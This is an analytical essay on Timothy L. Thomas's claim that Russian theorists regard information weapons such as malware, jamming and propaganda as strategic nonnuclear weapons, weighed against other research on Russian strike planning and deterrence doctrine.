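# Timothy L. Thomas on Russian information weapons as strategic nonnuclear weapons

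## Timothy Thomas and the Russian idea of an information weapon

In *Three Discussions of Russian Concepts* (2020), the American analyst Timothy L. Thomas argues that Russian military theorists treat information weapons as strategic nonnuclear weapons, meaning weapons that can affect the course of a war or the functioning of a whole state without a nuclear charge. The theorists apply the term to computer viruses, jammers, guided munitions and propaganda. Thomas holds that Russia can use these weapons to damage or deter an opponent without nuclear arms or ground forces.

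### The author and his two texts

According to the biography *About Timothy Thomas*, Thomas graduated from West Point and served in the 82nd Airborne Division as a company commander and brigade intelligence officer. He specialized in Soviet affairs and was director of Soviet studies at the US Army Russian Institute in Garmisch, Germany. He also worked as an inspector of Soviet tactical operations. He retired from the Army as a lieutenant colonel in 1993. As a civilian, he spent 27 years with the Foreign Military Studies Office in Kansas before joining MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, where he wrote for US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe. He has written nine books on Russian and Chinese military affairs.

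Thomas published the argument in two versions. The shorter is an article, "Information Weapons: Russia's Nonnuclear Strategic Weapons of Choice," in the Summer 2020 issue of *The Cyber Defense Review*, a journal of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. The longer is Chapter One of the MITRE report, which adds an appendix of Russian definitions from 1996 to 2019. The quotations that follow come from the chapter. The report's cover is dated March 2020, although the foreword describes the summer article as already published.

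Thomas went on to publish *Russian military art and advanced weaponry* (July 2020) and *Russia's Electronic Warfare Force* (September 2020) on related topics. He then wrote *Russian Robotics* (2021) and *Russia's Conduct of War* (2021) for a new sponsor, the US Army Futures and Concepts Center. The latter is a survey covering topics from General Staff strategy to hypersonic and nonlethal weapons. All of this work predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

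Thomas reads what Russian officers and military academics publish for one another, chiefly in *Military Thought*, *Army Journal* and the *Journal of the Academy of Military Science*, often in translations by Harold Orenstein. He does this because, as Thomas (2019) explains in *Russian Military Thought*, Western analysts tend to project their own concepts, such as hybrid warfare, onto Russian thinking and so miss where it is heading. The approach is good for learning which terms Russian military writers use and how they tend to argue, but it is a weaker guide to policy because a colonel's journal article may reflect a settled view of the General Staff, a faction's proposal or only the colonel's own opinion.

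### What counts as an information weapon

Major S. V. Markov offered one of the first definitions of an information weapon in 1996, in the journal *Bezopasnost* (Security), and Thomas reports that leading Russian specialists still refer to it. Markov defined the weapon as "a specially selected piece of information" that can change the information processes of a physical, biological or social system in the way the weapon's user intends. By this definition, the weapon is the information itself, whatever device carries it, and the target can be a person or a society as well as a computer.

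But nearly all the uses Markov then lists concern machines. An attacker can destroy, distort or steal data files, break through defenses to extract the data he wants, lock out authorized users, or disrupt technical equipment. He can also disable the telecommunications and computer systems that a society and its government depend on.

Four years later, five authors at the Institute of Systems Analysis in Moscow published a pamphlet, *The Information Weapon—A New Challenge to International Security*, which Thomas considers the first authoritative treatment. V. N. Tsygichko is the first listed author, and another, Andrey Krutskikh, later became President Putin's point man on cyber issues. The pamphlet sorts information weapons into six forms.

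| Form | How it works | Examples in the pamphlet |
|---|---|---|
| Precise location and destruction | Finds equipment by the signals it emits and directs conventional fire onto it | Strikes on individual elements of a command system |
| Effects on electronic components | Disables hardware for a time or for good | Microwave generators; resonance in the heads of hard disks; attacks on power supplies |
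| Effects on controlling software | Penetrates a system and copies, alters or disables its programs | Viruses and worms; a covert change to part of an algorithm; a shutdown that a chosen date or event sets off |
| Effects on the transfer of information | Blocks or corrupts signals between systems | Jamming from ground stations, helicopters and drones; air-dropped transmitters; floods of false requests |
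| Propaganda and disinformation | Puts a false picture in place of a true one | Messages that alter a population's values and morale; false data in navigation, weather and timing systems |
| Psychotronic weapons | Act on the will or the subconscious | Drugs; beam generators; hidden video frames; an image of God projected onto clouds |

Some of these groupings look odd to an outsider. A missile that homes in on a radar counts as an information weapon because it attacks a source of information. The guidance and reconnaissance subsystems of precision munitions also count, since they gather and process information. Propaganda is in the same row as false navigation data, presumably because both leave the equipment intact and distort what people learn from it. This breadth matters for Thomas's larger claim. Once long-range guided missiles count as information weapons, some information weapons are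 strategic almost by definition, and the real dispute is whether viruses and propaganda are strategic too.

Russian writers on the subject also repeat themselves and one another, so there may be less of a consensus than there appears to be. A 2001 paper from the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, repeats the six forms, but Tsygichko co-wrote that paper too. A definition that N. P. Shekhovtsov and Iu. E. Kuleshov published in 2012 follows Markov's list of uses almost item by item.

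Other writers broadened the idea in different ways. S. P. Rastorguyev argued in 2002 that the attacker need not supply any destructive energy, because the adversary already has all the means to destroy himself and the weapon only has to start the process. In 2014 S. S. Sulakshin described "cognitive weapons," a new generation of weapons that plant false scientific theories, concepts and strategies in an enemy country's intellectual life so that its own administration weakens its defenses. By 2019 V. F. Lata, V. A. Annenkov and V. F. Moiseev had defined information weapons as the totality of "technical, software, and other special resources" meant to disrupt an opponent's information processes, either through organized flows of energy or through selected and structured information. Markov's piece of information is only one half of this definition. Their examples include electronic warfare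 equipment, software that disables automated command systems, pharmacological agents and the mass media.

The Russian Defense Ministry gave a less detailed definition. Its 2011 *Conceptual Views*, on the armed forces' activities in information space, describes information weapons simply as the technologies, systems and methods for waging information warfare. This definition carries more authority than any journal article, but it commits the ministry to almost no claims about what the weapons can do.

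Thomas further widens the category himself. He calls the "big lie," the Kremlin's flat denial of well-documented facts, a different type of information weapon, relying here on American journalism rather than Russian theory. He also finds the concept in texts that never use the term. Major General V. D. Ryabchuk wrote in 2008 about how computer science adds a third dimension to a commander's will and intellect, and Thomas comments that Ryabchuk "strongly implies" that this is an information weapon. He reads a 2017 article by S. G. Chekinov and S. A. Bogdanov, two prominent military theorists, in the same way. These readings are plausible, but they are inferences and should count for less than passages in which a Russian author names the weapon and explains its purpose.

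### Machines, minds and reflexive control

Russian writers divide information warfare into two parts. The information-technical part targets machines, networks, sensors and command systems, and the information-psychological part targets people's beliefs, morale and decisions. Thomas (2019), in *Electrons, Underwater Cables, Satellites, and Creative Thought*, gives the example of a technical weapon called the Tirada-2S, a ground-based system that Russian reports say jams communications satellites. Fake social-media accounts that join Estonian debates to polarize them are an example of a psychological weapon.

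Thomas treats the psychological side as a modern form of Soviet "active measures," the KGB's operations to shape events in other countries. The KGB reportedly took material that was 95 percent objective and added something that turned it into disinformation. In a 2003 article in *Military Thought*, S. P. Nepobedimiy and V. F. Prokofyev list the targets as troop morale, public opinion and the other side's decision-making, and describe the goal as leading an opponent to make "unconscious decisions" that benefit one's own side.

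*Hacking for influence*, an article in *per Concordiam*, describes the same two-sided scheme as Thomas and adds an order of priority. Technical tools, such as unauthorized access to a network, are the means, and the end is to change an adversary's strategic behavior by manipulating his picture of reality.

Reflexive control is the Russian theory of how to do that. Its practitioners feed an opponent information that leads him to choose, seemingly freely, what they want him to do. In the procedure that Thomas assembles from Russian sources, planners first ask how the enemy sees their forces through his own intelligence system and what principles he uses to turn that knowledge into decisions. They then compose "information packets," which either conceal the real situation or depict one that does not exist, and send them while preparing and carrying out a mission. If the enemy reasons as they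 expected, he abandons his original plan for one that harms him. In a 2002 *Army Journal* article, Stanislav Ermak and Aleksandr Raskin include false information, coercive pressure, and interference with the opponent's decision-making algorithm among the methods.

Thomas illustrates the idea with a hypothetical case involving satellites. Russia has developed spacecraft that can approach and inspect others in orbit. Moscow could signal that such an inspection had revealed the purpose of an adversary's satellite, whether or not it had, and the adversary might then treat the satellite as compromised and rely on it less. The example shows why the technical and psychological sides are hard to separate in practice, since a spacecraft would be used to affect only what the satellite's owner believes. The method's weakness is that it works only if the planners have correctly guessed how the adversary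 thinks.

The sixth form in the pamphlet is psychotronic weapons. A 2002 article on nonlethal weapons by Tsygichko and Vladimir Dyachenko included telepathy, telekinesis and clairvoyance among the psychological kinds, which lacked scientific confirmation. Thomas notes that Russians have studied such things for decades without "known discernable results." He also discusses a 2011 article about generators and ultrasonic or infrared waves that would act on the human nervous system, and adds that "no actual results were offered, just these theories." The drugs on the list do affect people, but they act chemically, and a tranquilizer counts as an information weapon only under a very broad definition. "Psychotropic generators" nevertheless appear again in the 2019 article by Lata and his colleagues. A weapon's inclusion on a Russian list is therefore poor evidence that it works, or even that anyone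 has built it.

### The narrower word "cyber"

Western writers on many of the same activities tend to use the word "cyber," which refers to computers and networks. Russian official documents mostly do not use it. According to NATO StratCom COE, a research center on strategic communications, they use "information security" where a Western text would have "cybersecurity," and the Russian term covers society's cognitive integrity as well as the protection of critical networks. Russian military thinkers use "cyber" mainly for Western threats and activities. By Thomas's count, Russia's 2015 National Security Strategy refers to "information" 36 times and never mentions "cyber."

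Other specialists describe the same difference. Akimenko and Giles (2020), in *Russia's Cyber and Information Warfare*, treat Russian cyber activity as part of a far broader concept in which information is the most important object of operations, whatever the channel. Connell and Vogler (2017), in a study for the research organization CNA, found that Russian theorists define cyberwarfare differently from their Western counterparts and that the Kremlin also uses it differently. They also found that Russian officials regard the free flow of information over the internet as both a threat and an opportunity. An analyst who searches only for malware will therefore miss the jammers and television channels that Russian planners may intend to use with it.

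The contrast between Russian and Western views can be overdrawn. Thomas writes that the West seldom considers information a weapon. But the 2000 pamphlet defines information war as securing information superiority by damaging the enemy's information, processes and systems while protecting one's own. Thomas remarks that this resembles the American definition of the time, though he does not know why the pamphlet uses it. The United States also has electronic warfare, precision munitions and psychological operations. The Russian approach differs in grouping them all under one name, which makes it easy to assume that every weapon in the group can do what only the most destructive ones can.

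## The case that information weapons are strategic nonnuclear weapons

Thomas builds his argument from more than two decades of Russian publications. No Russian author he quotes makes the full argument, so its strength depends on how well passages by different writers fit together.

### The argument step by step

Thomas writes that Russians consider information weapons strategic because they can act even on distant continents. A virus or a broadcast can cross an ocean without a long-range missile or a nearby base. In his 2019 report, Thomas cites Chekinov, who wrote in 2010 that orbiting weapons "would give a global dimension to armed struggle," and Vladimir Slipchenko, who expected information confrontations to outgrow the strategic level and become planetary. According to Russia's 2014 Military Doctrine, which Thomas also cites, information can affect an enemy throughout the depth of his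 territory.

A weapon's reach matters only if it does enough damage. Slipchenko, a major general, developed the idea of "noncontact war," in which long-range precision fire and information attacks largely replace clashes between armies. He predicted in a 2002 *Army Journal* article that information weapons would disable entire combat, economic and social systems. In his 2001 book *Noncontact Wars*, he wrote that countries were creating "strategic non-nuclear forces" that would be widely used and would later help to deter opponents. Some Russians had feared such damage for years. At a 1995 conference in Moscow that Thomas attended, the scientist V. I. Tsymbal said that Russia reserved the right to answer a strategic information attack with a nuclear first strike.

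Thomas finds information weapons in Russia's war plans, in the strategic operation to destroy critically important targets (SODCIT), which calls for long-range strikes on the facilities an enemy state most depends on. According to a 2013 article in the journal *Air-Space Defense*, the operation requires satellites to find targets, intercept electronic signals, monitor the weather, provide navigation, relay communications and assess the damage. A 2014 article in *Military Thought* lists SODCIT last in a sequence of uses for long-range guided munitions, after demonstration strikes and limited strikes that would press the enemy to stop fighting.

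Information weapons also suit the initial period of war. Thomas traces Russian writers' concern with this period to the German invasion of an unprepared Soviet Union. In a 2012 article, Chekinov and Bogdanov described it as the time when states create favorable conditions for committing their main forces, and argued that a side must achieve its major objectives then. Thomas extends the idea to malware that a state secretly plants in an opponent's infrastructure during peacetime. He thinks such malware could bring victory before the fighting starts, or disorganize the opponent enough for other weapons to destroy its systems more easily.

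I. N. Chibisov and V. A. Vodkin described in 2011 how an army might use these weapons in combat. Their "information-strike operation" is a coordinated set of attacks on the enemy's information resources and on his command of troops and weapons. Planners first study the enemy's command system and choose targets for fire and jamming. The operation then has three stages:

1. The attackers disorganize the information systems that support the enemy's intelligence, air defense and missile defense.
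2. Under cover of jamming, they carry out destructive strikes involving shorter-range rockets.
3. They disorganize the information support for the enemy's aviation and field artillery.

Nepobedimiy and Prokofyev had discussed such operations in 2003, with the 1991 Gulf War in mind. In that war, precision weapons worked together with navigation, intelligence, communications and electronic warfare systems. Specialists then began to consider whether a force could achieve its military objectives without land forces, and that part of Thomas's thesis comes from this idea.

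In a 2016 speech to the Academy of Military Science, General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, called information resources "one of the most effective types of weapons" and said that their extensive use could destabilize a country from within in a matter of days.

In their 2012 article, Shekhovtsov and Kuleshov argue that a state would want information weapons because they are versatile, covert, drastic in their effects and cheap for what they achieve. The user can choose the time and place of an attack, disguise the weapon as a tool for protecting intellectual property, and act anonymously without declaring war. Shekhovtsov and Kuleshov expect the heaviest losses when an attacker targets command systems and the human mind.

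### Where Thomas goes beyond his sources

The claim that reach makes these weapons strategic is Thomas's own, since he cites no Russian author for it. Chekinov was writing about orbiting weapons that hit military targets. Reach is also a poor test of whether a weapon is strategic, because an ordinary shortwave radio station can reach several continents.

Slipchenko's term "strategic non-nuclear forces" probably covers less than Thomas's argument requires. The passages that Thomas cites from *Noncontact Wars* concern weapons that depend on information technology, such as beam weapons, systems that link reconnaissance directly to fire, and massive precision strikes based on satellite intelligence. In *Russia's Evolution Toward a Unified Strategic Operation*, a RAND study, Reach, Demus and colleagues (2023) report that Slipchenko also estimated Russia would need at least 9,000 and possibly as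 many as 70,000 long-range munitions in a future war. General-Colonel Andrian Danilevich, a leading Soviet war planner, had already used "strategic nonnuclear forces" in 1992 to mean long-range precision munitions.

The 2002 article supports Thomas better, because in it Slipchenko says information weapons themselves can disable whole systems. But this was a forecast, and he expected electronic suppression to remain the most important component, mentioning cybernetic warfare only as a promising field. Thomas also paraphrases the article, so it is unclear whether Slipchenko himself called information weapons strategic and nonnuclear or whether Thomas drew that conclusion. Thomas adds that most of Slipchenko's predictions have come true, citing the rise of electronic warfare as a separate branch and the echoes of Slipchenko's theory in Gerasimov's speeches. These examples show Slipchenko's influence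 inside the Russian armed forces, but they don't show whether an information attack can disable an economy.

Thomas also infers the link between the initial period of war and planted malware. He brings up malware himself and then states that "such technologies" are information weapons. In the passage closest to his point, Chekinov and Bogdanov warn that "the aggressor country" will probably launch a large information operation in peacetime. The preparations they describe for Russia are more conventional, such as mobilizing reserves, moving units and broadcasting false information to deceive enemy reconnaissance. The 2001 PIR Center paper, which Thomas uses elsewhere in his chapter, is a better source. It lists as one advantage of information weapons the chance to prepare a battlefield covertly, years in advance, by placing software.

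Other researchers agree with Thomas that the opening phase is important. According to RAND, Russian planners intend to strike first if they think war is inevitable, because they believe NATO's conventional long-range strikes could be decisive at the outset. But in *Russian Military Strategy*, Reach, Blanc and Geist (2022) also see Russian leaders' efforts to build a more effective mobilization system as a sign that they are preparing for a long war. In a long war, engineers would have time to repair much of what planted malware had disabled in the first days.

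Chibisov and Vodkin explicitly give information weapons an essential role in the information-strike operation. However, the targets they list are mostly military units and the systems that support them. An attack on these targets would be strategic if it paralyzed an army's command thoroughly enough to change the course of the war. It would not by itself disable an economy or a government, which Slipchenko's forecast requires.

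### What the strike plan contains

Thomas's reading of SODCIT rests on an inference. In the Russian articles he quotes, missiles destroy the targets, while satellites and software support the strikes. Because the supporting systems rely on information technologies, Thomas concludes that SODCIT "implies" the extended use of information weapons. By that reasoning, a weather satellite that helps planners choose a missile would also be a strategic weapon. Such a broad classification has some Russian precedent. A. A. Tsepelev, writing in *Military Thought* in 2018, called even over-the-horizon radar stations defensive information weapons.

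Thomas was more cautious in 2019, when he wrote that the open military literature contains very little about SODCIT and that cyber operations were "most likely" one aspect of it.

Reach and colleagues describe SODCIT differently. They date its adoption to about 2008, when Russia was preparing for a small but growing number of long-range conventional weapons. Because Russia kept a separate operation for its nuclear forces, they infer that the plan was for conventional strikes on military and civilian infrastructure deep inside NATO territory.

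Some time before 2020, Russia merged SODCIT with the nuclear operation, reportedly so that planners could divide targets efficiently between nuclear and nonnuclear weapons. A 2017 Russian military dictionary defines the combined operation as using conventional strategic weapons together with "a strictly limited number of strategic nuclear strikes." So when Thomas published his argument in 2020, SODCIT had probably ceased to exist as a separate operation, and its replacement was partly nuclear. A list of research topics in *Russian War of War*, from the Russia Strategic Initiative at US European Command, is consistent with this, since it includes the Operation of Strategic Deterrence Forces and two other strategic operations but not SODCIT.

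Reach and colleagues expect a further merger in the 2030s or later, into what they call the unified strategic operation. It would join the combined strike operation to the operation that Russia's general-purpose forces conduct in local wars. The Russian Defense Ministry has no official definition of the unified operation, so the researchers reconstruct its tasks from Russian military writing. The researchers list cyber weapons, cruise missiles and aircraft among the means of attacking critically important infrastructure. They also expect Russia to use electronic warfare against NATO's command and reconnaissance systems and to attack NATO's satellites.

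This reconstruction is better evidence for Thomas than anything he quotes about SODCIT. In their conclusion, Reach and colleagues classify long-range guided munitions, electronic warfare, counterspace weapons and cyber weapons as strategic nonnuclear weapons. But they list reflexive control separately, so their classification supports the information-technical half of his thesis but not the information-psychological half. They also found no evidence that Russian officers think electronic warfare, space and cyber capabilities could fully make up for a shortage of conventional missiles.

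### A missile, malware and a social media campaign

A strategic weapon needs both a strategic purpose and a credible way of affecting a whole war or state. If purpose were enough, psychotronic generators would qualify because their inventors had strategic ambitions for them. Information weapons differ greatly in how well they meet the second requirement.

A satellite-guided cruise missile with a conventional warhead easily qualifies as a strategic nonnuclear weapon. Enough of these missiles aimed at a country's power stations can plausibly disrupt the whole state. Andrei Kokoshin, a former deputy defense minister, wrote in 2014 about using such strikes to take down the power plants that supply very large cities. Since the Russian category already includes guided missiles, Thomas's thesis is nearly true by definition for them. But the explosive does the damage, so calling the missile an information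 weapon adds nothing to our understanding of its power. The effect also depends on how many missiles are available, and Reach and colleagues think Russia's stock in late 2021 was probably well below even Slipchenko's minimum of 9,000.

Malware in a power grid is an information weapon whether it cuts power to one district for an hour or shuts down the national grid. To show that it is strategic, an analyst needs evidence that the attacker can keep his access until he wants to use it, and that the outage would be wide and long enough to hamper a government or an army even after operators try to restore power by hand.

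In 2020, the Russian author Yu. I. Starodubtsev and two coauthors wrote that cyber weapons could paralyze critical systems to the point of "total economic degradation of a state." This claim is more explicit than any Thomas quotes about cyber weapons, but it is a prediction. Reach and colleagues consider Russian cyberattacks a possibly serious threat to civilian infrastructure in Europe and the United States, and leave the lasting effects on war and society for further study.

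A social media campaign counts as an information weapon because it targets minds. Its organizers may well want to destabilize a state. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, describes a Russian concept of strategic attack that includes worsening the political situation inside the target country. But the campaign depends on more steps than the malware to have a strategic effect. People have to see the messages, change their minds, and then act differently in large enough numbers to alter an election, a mobilization or a government decision. An analyst must also rule out that existing grievances would have produced the same result without the campaign.

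### Journal articles and official policy

A critic could object that most of this evidence comes from military journals rather than official policy. Reach and colleagues raise this concern about their most important source, a 2019 article in *Military Thought* that predicts the unified strategic operation. They note that the article gives its authors' view of where Russian planning was going and is not official doctrine.

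The critic could add that Russian authors often describe what they think the West does. Gerasimov called information resources a weapon while discussing "color revolutions," uprisings that he said foreign states organize, in a published speech about defending Russia against them. Shekhovtsov and Kuleshov conclude from their list of advantages that information weapons are "extremely dangerous." An article by R. A. Durnev and two colleagues on how cyberattacks could cause industrial disasters is about preventing disasters that an adversary provokes.

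Senior officials have nevertheless expressed the same ideas, sometimes without attributing them to an enemy. Sergey Ivanov, defense minister until February 2007, described information as a weapon "that allows us to carry out would-be military actions" in almost any theater without military power. This is stronger than Gerasimov's remark, although "us" could mean any modern state. Thomas takes the quotation from a book by Oscar Jonsson, who took it from an article by Steve Blank. In 2013 Russia's Security Council warned that information technologies used as weapons could threaten strategic stability. The Defense Ministry's own definition of information confrontation, quoted in *per Concordiam*, gives its purpose as inflicting damage on an opponent "by means of information."

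Writers of journal articles also differ in rank. When the 2019 article appeared, its lead author, Andrei Sterlin, headed a department in the General Staff directorate that plans how Russia would use its armed forces. An officer who writes about an enemy's methods may also reveal which methods he thinks are effective. Durnev and his colleagues predicted that destroying factories, transport systems and energy facilities would long remain necessary for success in combat. Reach and colleagues take this as a hint that Russia must make such attacks too.

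The objection therefore fails against the general claim that Russian officials see information as a means of attack. It is stronger against the specific claim that information weapons rank as strategic nonnuclear weapons, because no official calls them that in these statements.

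## Whether Russian deterrence theory includes information weapons, cyber and AI

If Russian theorists classify information weapons as strategic nonnuclear weapons, their writing on deterrence should reflect this, because that is where they discuss what strategic nonnuclear weapons are for.

### A broader idea of deterrence

In Western usage, a state deters an attack by threatening to punish the attacker or by making the attack likely to fail, and strategic deterrence relies mostly on nuclear weapons. The Russian concept of strategic deterrence combines nuclear, conventional and nonmilitary means, and Russia applies it in both peace and war. A limited missile strike that makes an enemy stop fighting therefore counts as deterrence in Russian theory, although a Western strategist would more likely call it coercion.

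In *Russia and strategic non-nuclear deterrence*, Akimenko (2021) traces the concept through Russia's military doctrines. The 2000 doctrine, written when the armed forces were weak, relied on nuclear weapons against all threats, including conventional ones. The 2010 doctrine set stricter conditions for nuclear use and introduced strategic deterrence. The 2014 doctrine added nonnuclear deterrence, meaning nonnuclear foreign policy, military and military-technical measures that prevent aggression.

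The Defense Ministry's military encyclopedia defines strategic deterrence as a system of measures to keep another side from taking military action that could cause damage "on a strategic scale." Some of these measures use force, including nuclear force. The rest are political, diplomatic, legal, economic, ideological, scientific-technical "and others." The entry does not mention information or cyber operations, but Akimenko thinks they "must be assumed" to be among the nonforce measures. This is plausible, but it would class them with diplomacy and law rather than with weapons such as cruise missiles.

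In *The Evolving Russian Concept of Strategic Deterrence*, Fink (2017) describes a spectrum from nonmilitary means to strategic nuclear forces. She considers the nonmilitary means important to how Russia expects to win, but argues that the strategy fundamentally depends on convincing an opponent that Russia would use military force. So a tool can be part of strategic deterrence without having strategic effects of its own, and Thomas needs to show more than that Russian deterrence theory includes information weapons.

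### Nuclear answers to information attacks

Tsymbal warned in 1995 of the catastrophic damage that an information attack might do to, for example, "the economy or government control." He threatened nuclear strikes on the systems and forces directing the attack, and then on the aggressor state. Thomas attributes the threat to Russia's inability to compete in information warfare at the time.

In this warning, nuclear weapons are meant to deter an information attack. The warning is good evidence that a prominent Russian scientist saw such an attack as a strategic danger, but it doesn't support the claim that Russia could deter anyone with information weapons of its own.

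Thomas took up the same problem soon afterward in *Deterring Information Warfare: A New Strategic Challenge* (1996), an article for the US Army War College's quarterly *Parameters*. As the title indicates, Thomas again treated information warfare as something a state needs to deter. By 2020 Thomas was also presenting information as a means of deterring others.

Thomas wrote in 2020 that Russia was "far removed from the days" when it threatened to answer an information attack with nuclear weapons. But Russia appears to have kept part of that threat in its nuclear doctrine. The version Putin approved in November 2024 allows nuclear use if an adversary acts against critical state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The 2020 version had a similar clause. Neither clause is limited to particular weapons, so a cyberattack on nuclear command systems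 could meet the condition.

The 2024 doctrine also allows a nuclear response to conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version required a threat to the existence of the state. A cyberattack on Russian banks, which is closer to what Tsymbal feared, would still not clearly meet either 2024 condition. The clauses concern attacks on Russia, so they don't show whether Russian planners expect their own information weapons to deter anyone.

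### Deterrence or persuasion

Thomas uses the term "information deterrence" to mean dissuading an opponent with information itself. He credits the idea to Slipchenko, but the examples are Thomas's own.

The Status-6 is a top-secret Russian torpedo that appeared on Russian television, supposedly by accident. Thomas regards the broadcast as an influence operation to counter Prompt Global Strike, an American program for hitting distant targets quickly with conventional weapons. If he is right, the broadcast was an attempt at deterrence, since it gave American planners a new reason to fear retaliation. But the threat came from the torpedo, which Russia later named Poseidon and describes as nuclear-armed, and the broadcast only publicized it. Every deterrent needs some such publicity, because a weapon cannot affect an opponent's decisions if he has never heard of it.

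The other example is the Arctic, which Russia has spent much time and money mapping digitally to support its legal claims at the United Nations. Thomas argues that if Russia proves its case with these images and numbers, it may reserve the region's oil and gas for itself and will have "informationally deterred" other countries from entering. He adds that this fits the "containment" role of Russian deterrence better than its usual "intimidation" role.

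Even so, this is persuasion rather than deterrence, because a government that accepts a claim on good evidence isn't acting out of fear of harm. Russian warships might also keep other countries out, but then the warships would be the deterrent. And if a map can deter in Thomas's sense, so can any evidence a state submits in a border dispute.

Kokoshin, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, gives Thomas better support. In a 2019 article in the *Journal of the Academy of Military Science*, he directly connects information with deterrence in the ordinary sense, writing that a state can deter confrontations if it can influence its opponent through information, for instance politically or psychologically. However, he adds that such influence depends on "a persuasive, carefully thought-out demonstration" of Russia's military capabilities. On this account, information deters by convincing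 the opponent that Russia has formidable forces. Kokoshin also warns that fakes and deliberate disinformation can contribute to escalation, so the same tools could make deterrence fail.

Malware is difficult to demonstrate in this way. Russia can test one missile in public and still have the rest, but if it shows an opponent the malware in his power grid, he can remove it. Russia would have to make vague threats or rely on its reputation from earlier attacks. Propaganda has a different problem, because it often works best when the audience does not recognize its source, whereas a threat works only if the target knows who is making it.

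According to *per Concordiam*, Russia regards its information warfare against the West as a "threat-neutralizing measure" that deters hostile activity. A divided or confused opponent may fail to act, but this is closer to disabling him than to deterring him, because he need not have weighed the consequences and decided against acting.

### Precision weapons at the center

When Russian leaders discuss nonnuclear deterrence, they mostly talk about missiles. Akimenko reports that in December 2020 Putin called for stronger nonnuclear deterrent forces, "first of all precision weapons." Two months later, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu said that hypersonic weapons would be the backbone of these forces. Gerasimov had said in 2018 that new weapons would make it possible to shift "the principal portion of strategic deterrence tasks" from nuclear to nonnuclear forces. Thomas himself attributes this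 shift to "precision means" in his 2021 survey.

*Lengthening the bridge* (Massicot, 2021) reviews four articles from *Military Thought* on what nonnuclear weapons could do before a war turns nuclear. The 2019 article by Sterlin, A. Protasov and S. Kreidin, which also predicts the unified strategic operation, is the most authoritative of the four on general strategy. They deny that strategic nonnuclear weapons are "a rational military-economic alternative to nuclear weapons," because nuclear weapons cause widespread and permanent damage at a lower cost.

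Sterlin and his coauthors instead give nonnuclear weapons supporting tasks. In a regional conflict, these weapons would destroy the most serious nonnuclear threats and stop the enemy's operations before the fighting crossed the nuclear threshold. In a global conflict, they would attack American missile defenses, especially those at sea, so that enough Russian nuclear missiles could get through in retaliation. The nonnuclear weapons could also hit fixed targets such as fuel and energy complexes, inflicting what the authors call "dosed damage."

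This weakens Thomas's claim that information weapons can "induce deterrence" without nuclear weapons. If Sterlin and his coauthors think that accurate long-range missiles still need nuclear forces behind them, they probably don't think malware could deter an adversary without them. Thomas could still be right that information weapons are strategic, since a weapon can be strategic while only complementing nuclear arms.

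General O. Salyukov, commander of the Russian Ground Forces, and Colonel A. Shigin made a similar case for missiles in 2021. They want new long-range weapons whose selective use would be comparable to using very low-yield nuclear weapons. They also hope to extend the range of the Iskander missile and adapt the naval Kalibr cruise missile for launch from land.

A December 2020 article by A. Evsiukov and A. Khriapin, of the General Staff academy's Center for Military Strategic Studies, fits Thomas's thesis better. They discuss the Kinzhal air-launched missile and Peresvet, a laser for use against reconnaissance satellites. They expect such weapons to disrupt the enemy's information, reconnaissance and command systems. Peresvet is an information weapon under the broad Russian definition because it attacks a source of information.

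Other analysts also count some information-technical weapons as part of Russian deterrence. Akimenko's list of Russia's nonnuclear deterrent capabilities includes electronic warfare systems such as the Murmansk-BN, a "strategic" jammer that suppresses high-frequency signals over a wide area. Fink includes means of disrupting an opponent's command, communications and reconnaissance. She is less definite about cyber. Russian military writings point to cyberattacks early in a conflict, and she writes that Russia would "presumably" also use them to disable some of the targets of its precision strikes. This could leave the opponent confused about what the strikes were meant to achieve.

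Massicot reports no task for malware or propaganda in the four articles. Their absence is only limited evidence against Thomas, because NATO StratCom COE finds that publicly available Russian doctrines do not explicitly mention cyber operations. Cyber weapons could still have a role in classified plans.

### Where each reading does better

The precision-strike reading better explains what officials say and which targets military planners assign to which weapons. It also explains why Russian writers worry so much about missile numbers. Akimenko gives estimates of more than 100 Kalibr missiles and about 50 Iskander-M missiles a year, which is few for a war with NATO. He also cites a 2019 Russian article that CNA had analyzed. It argues that nobody has ever prevented a regional or global war by threatening nonnuclear retaliation, and concludes that Russia must keep relying on nuclear threats.

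Thomas's reading better explains why Russian theorists put ideological measures and missile strikes into one concept, and why Russia keeps trying to influence opponents in peacetime. It also offers a reason for interest in information weapons, which look cheap beside a large missile force. However, Reach and colleagues found no evidence that Russian officers see these weapons as a full substitute for missiles.

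Some Russian authors went as far as Thomas suggests. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, report that before 2022 some argued that new information means could achieve effects similar to those of conventional or even nuclear weapons, and that manipulation and deception might even avert a war. But they add that such debates do not entirely match how the Defense Ministry prepares for conflict. Throughout the 2010s and 2020s, the military continued to develop weapons for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence. The precision-strike reading is therefore a better guide than Thomas's to what Russia has built.

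### Artificial intelligence

Thomas says very little about AI in his 2020 chapter. He calls AI and quantum computing "beyond the scope of this article" and mentions them because they are important to how information weapons will evolve. His source is Kokoshin's 2019 article, which describes AI systems, robotics and military confrontations in space as information-based technologies. Thomas acknowledges that Kokoshin never uses the term "information weapon" but concludes that he implies it.

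The inference is weak. A confrontation in space is an activity rather than a weapon, and an AI system can process information without being a weapon, as when it schedules truck repairs. Kokoshin was more concerned with risk. In Thomas's summary, he warned that some, if not all, AI applications may have unexpected consequences, particularly in decision-making and command. He wanted war games to include information confrontations and struggles for superiority in cyberspace, so that commanders would have precedents to draw on when using decision-support systems.

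Thomas gave AI more space in his 2021 survey. He found only one article in contemporary Russian military journals with "artificial intelligence" in its title, and it was about forecasting. He comes closest to treating AI as an information weapon when he discusses a nonmilitary article by Darya Bazarkina and Yevgeny Pashentsev on malicious uses of AI. They discuss deepfakes that could cause a financial panic or a war, and "prognostic weapons," which would use predictions from large data sets to steer events such as elections or civil unrest. Thomas thinks this has implications for the information-psychological side of warfare. However, Bazarkina and Pashentsev were describing threats that society should guard against, not weapons that Russia had or planned to use as deterrents.

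The last article that Massicot reviews, by the retired colonels G. Vokin and M. Makarov (2020), links AI to nonnuclear deterrence more directly. They propose a new class of "distance cybernetic weapons," by which they mean a combination of missile technology, aviation, robotics and electronics, not malware.

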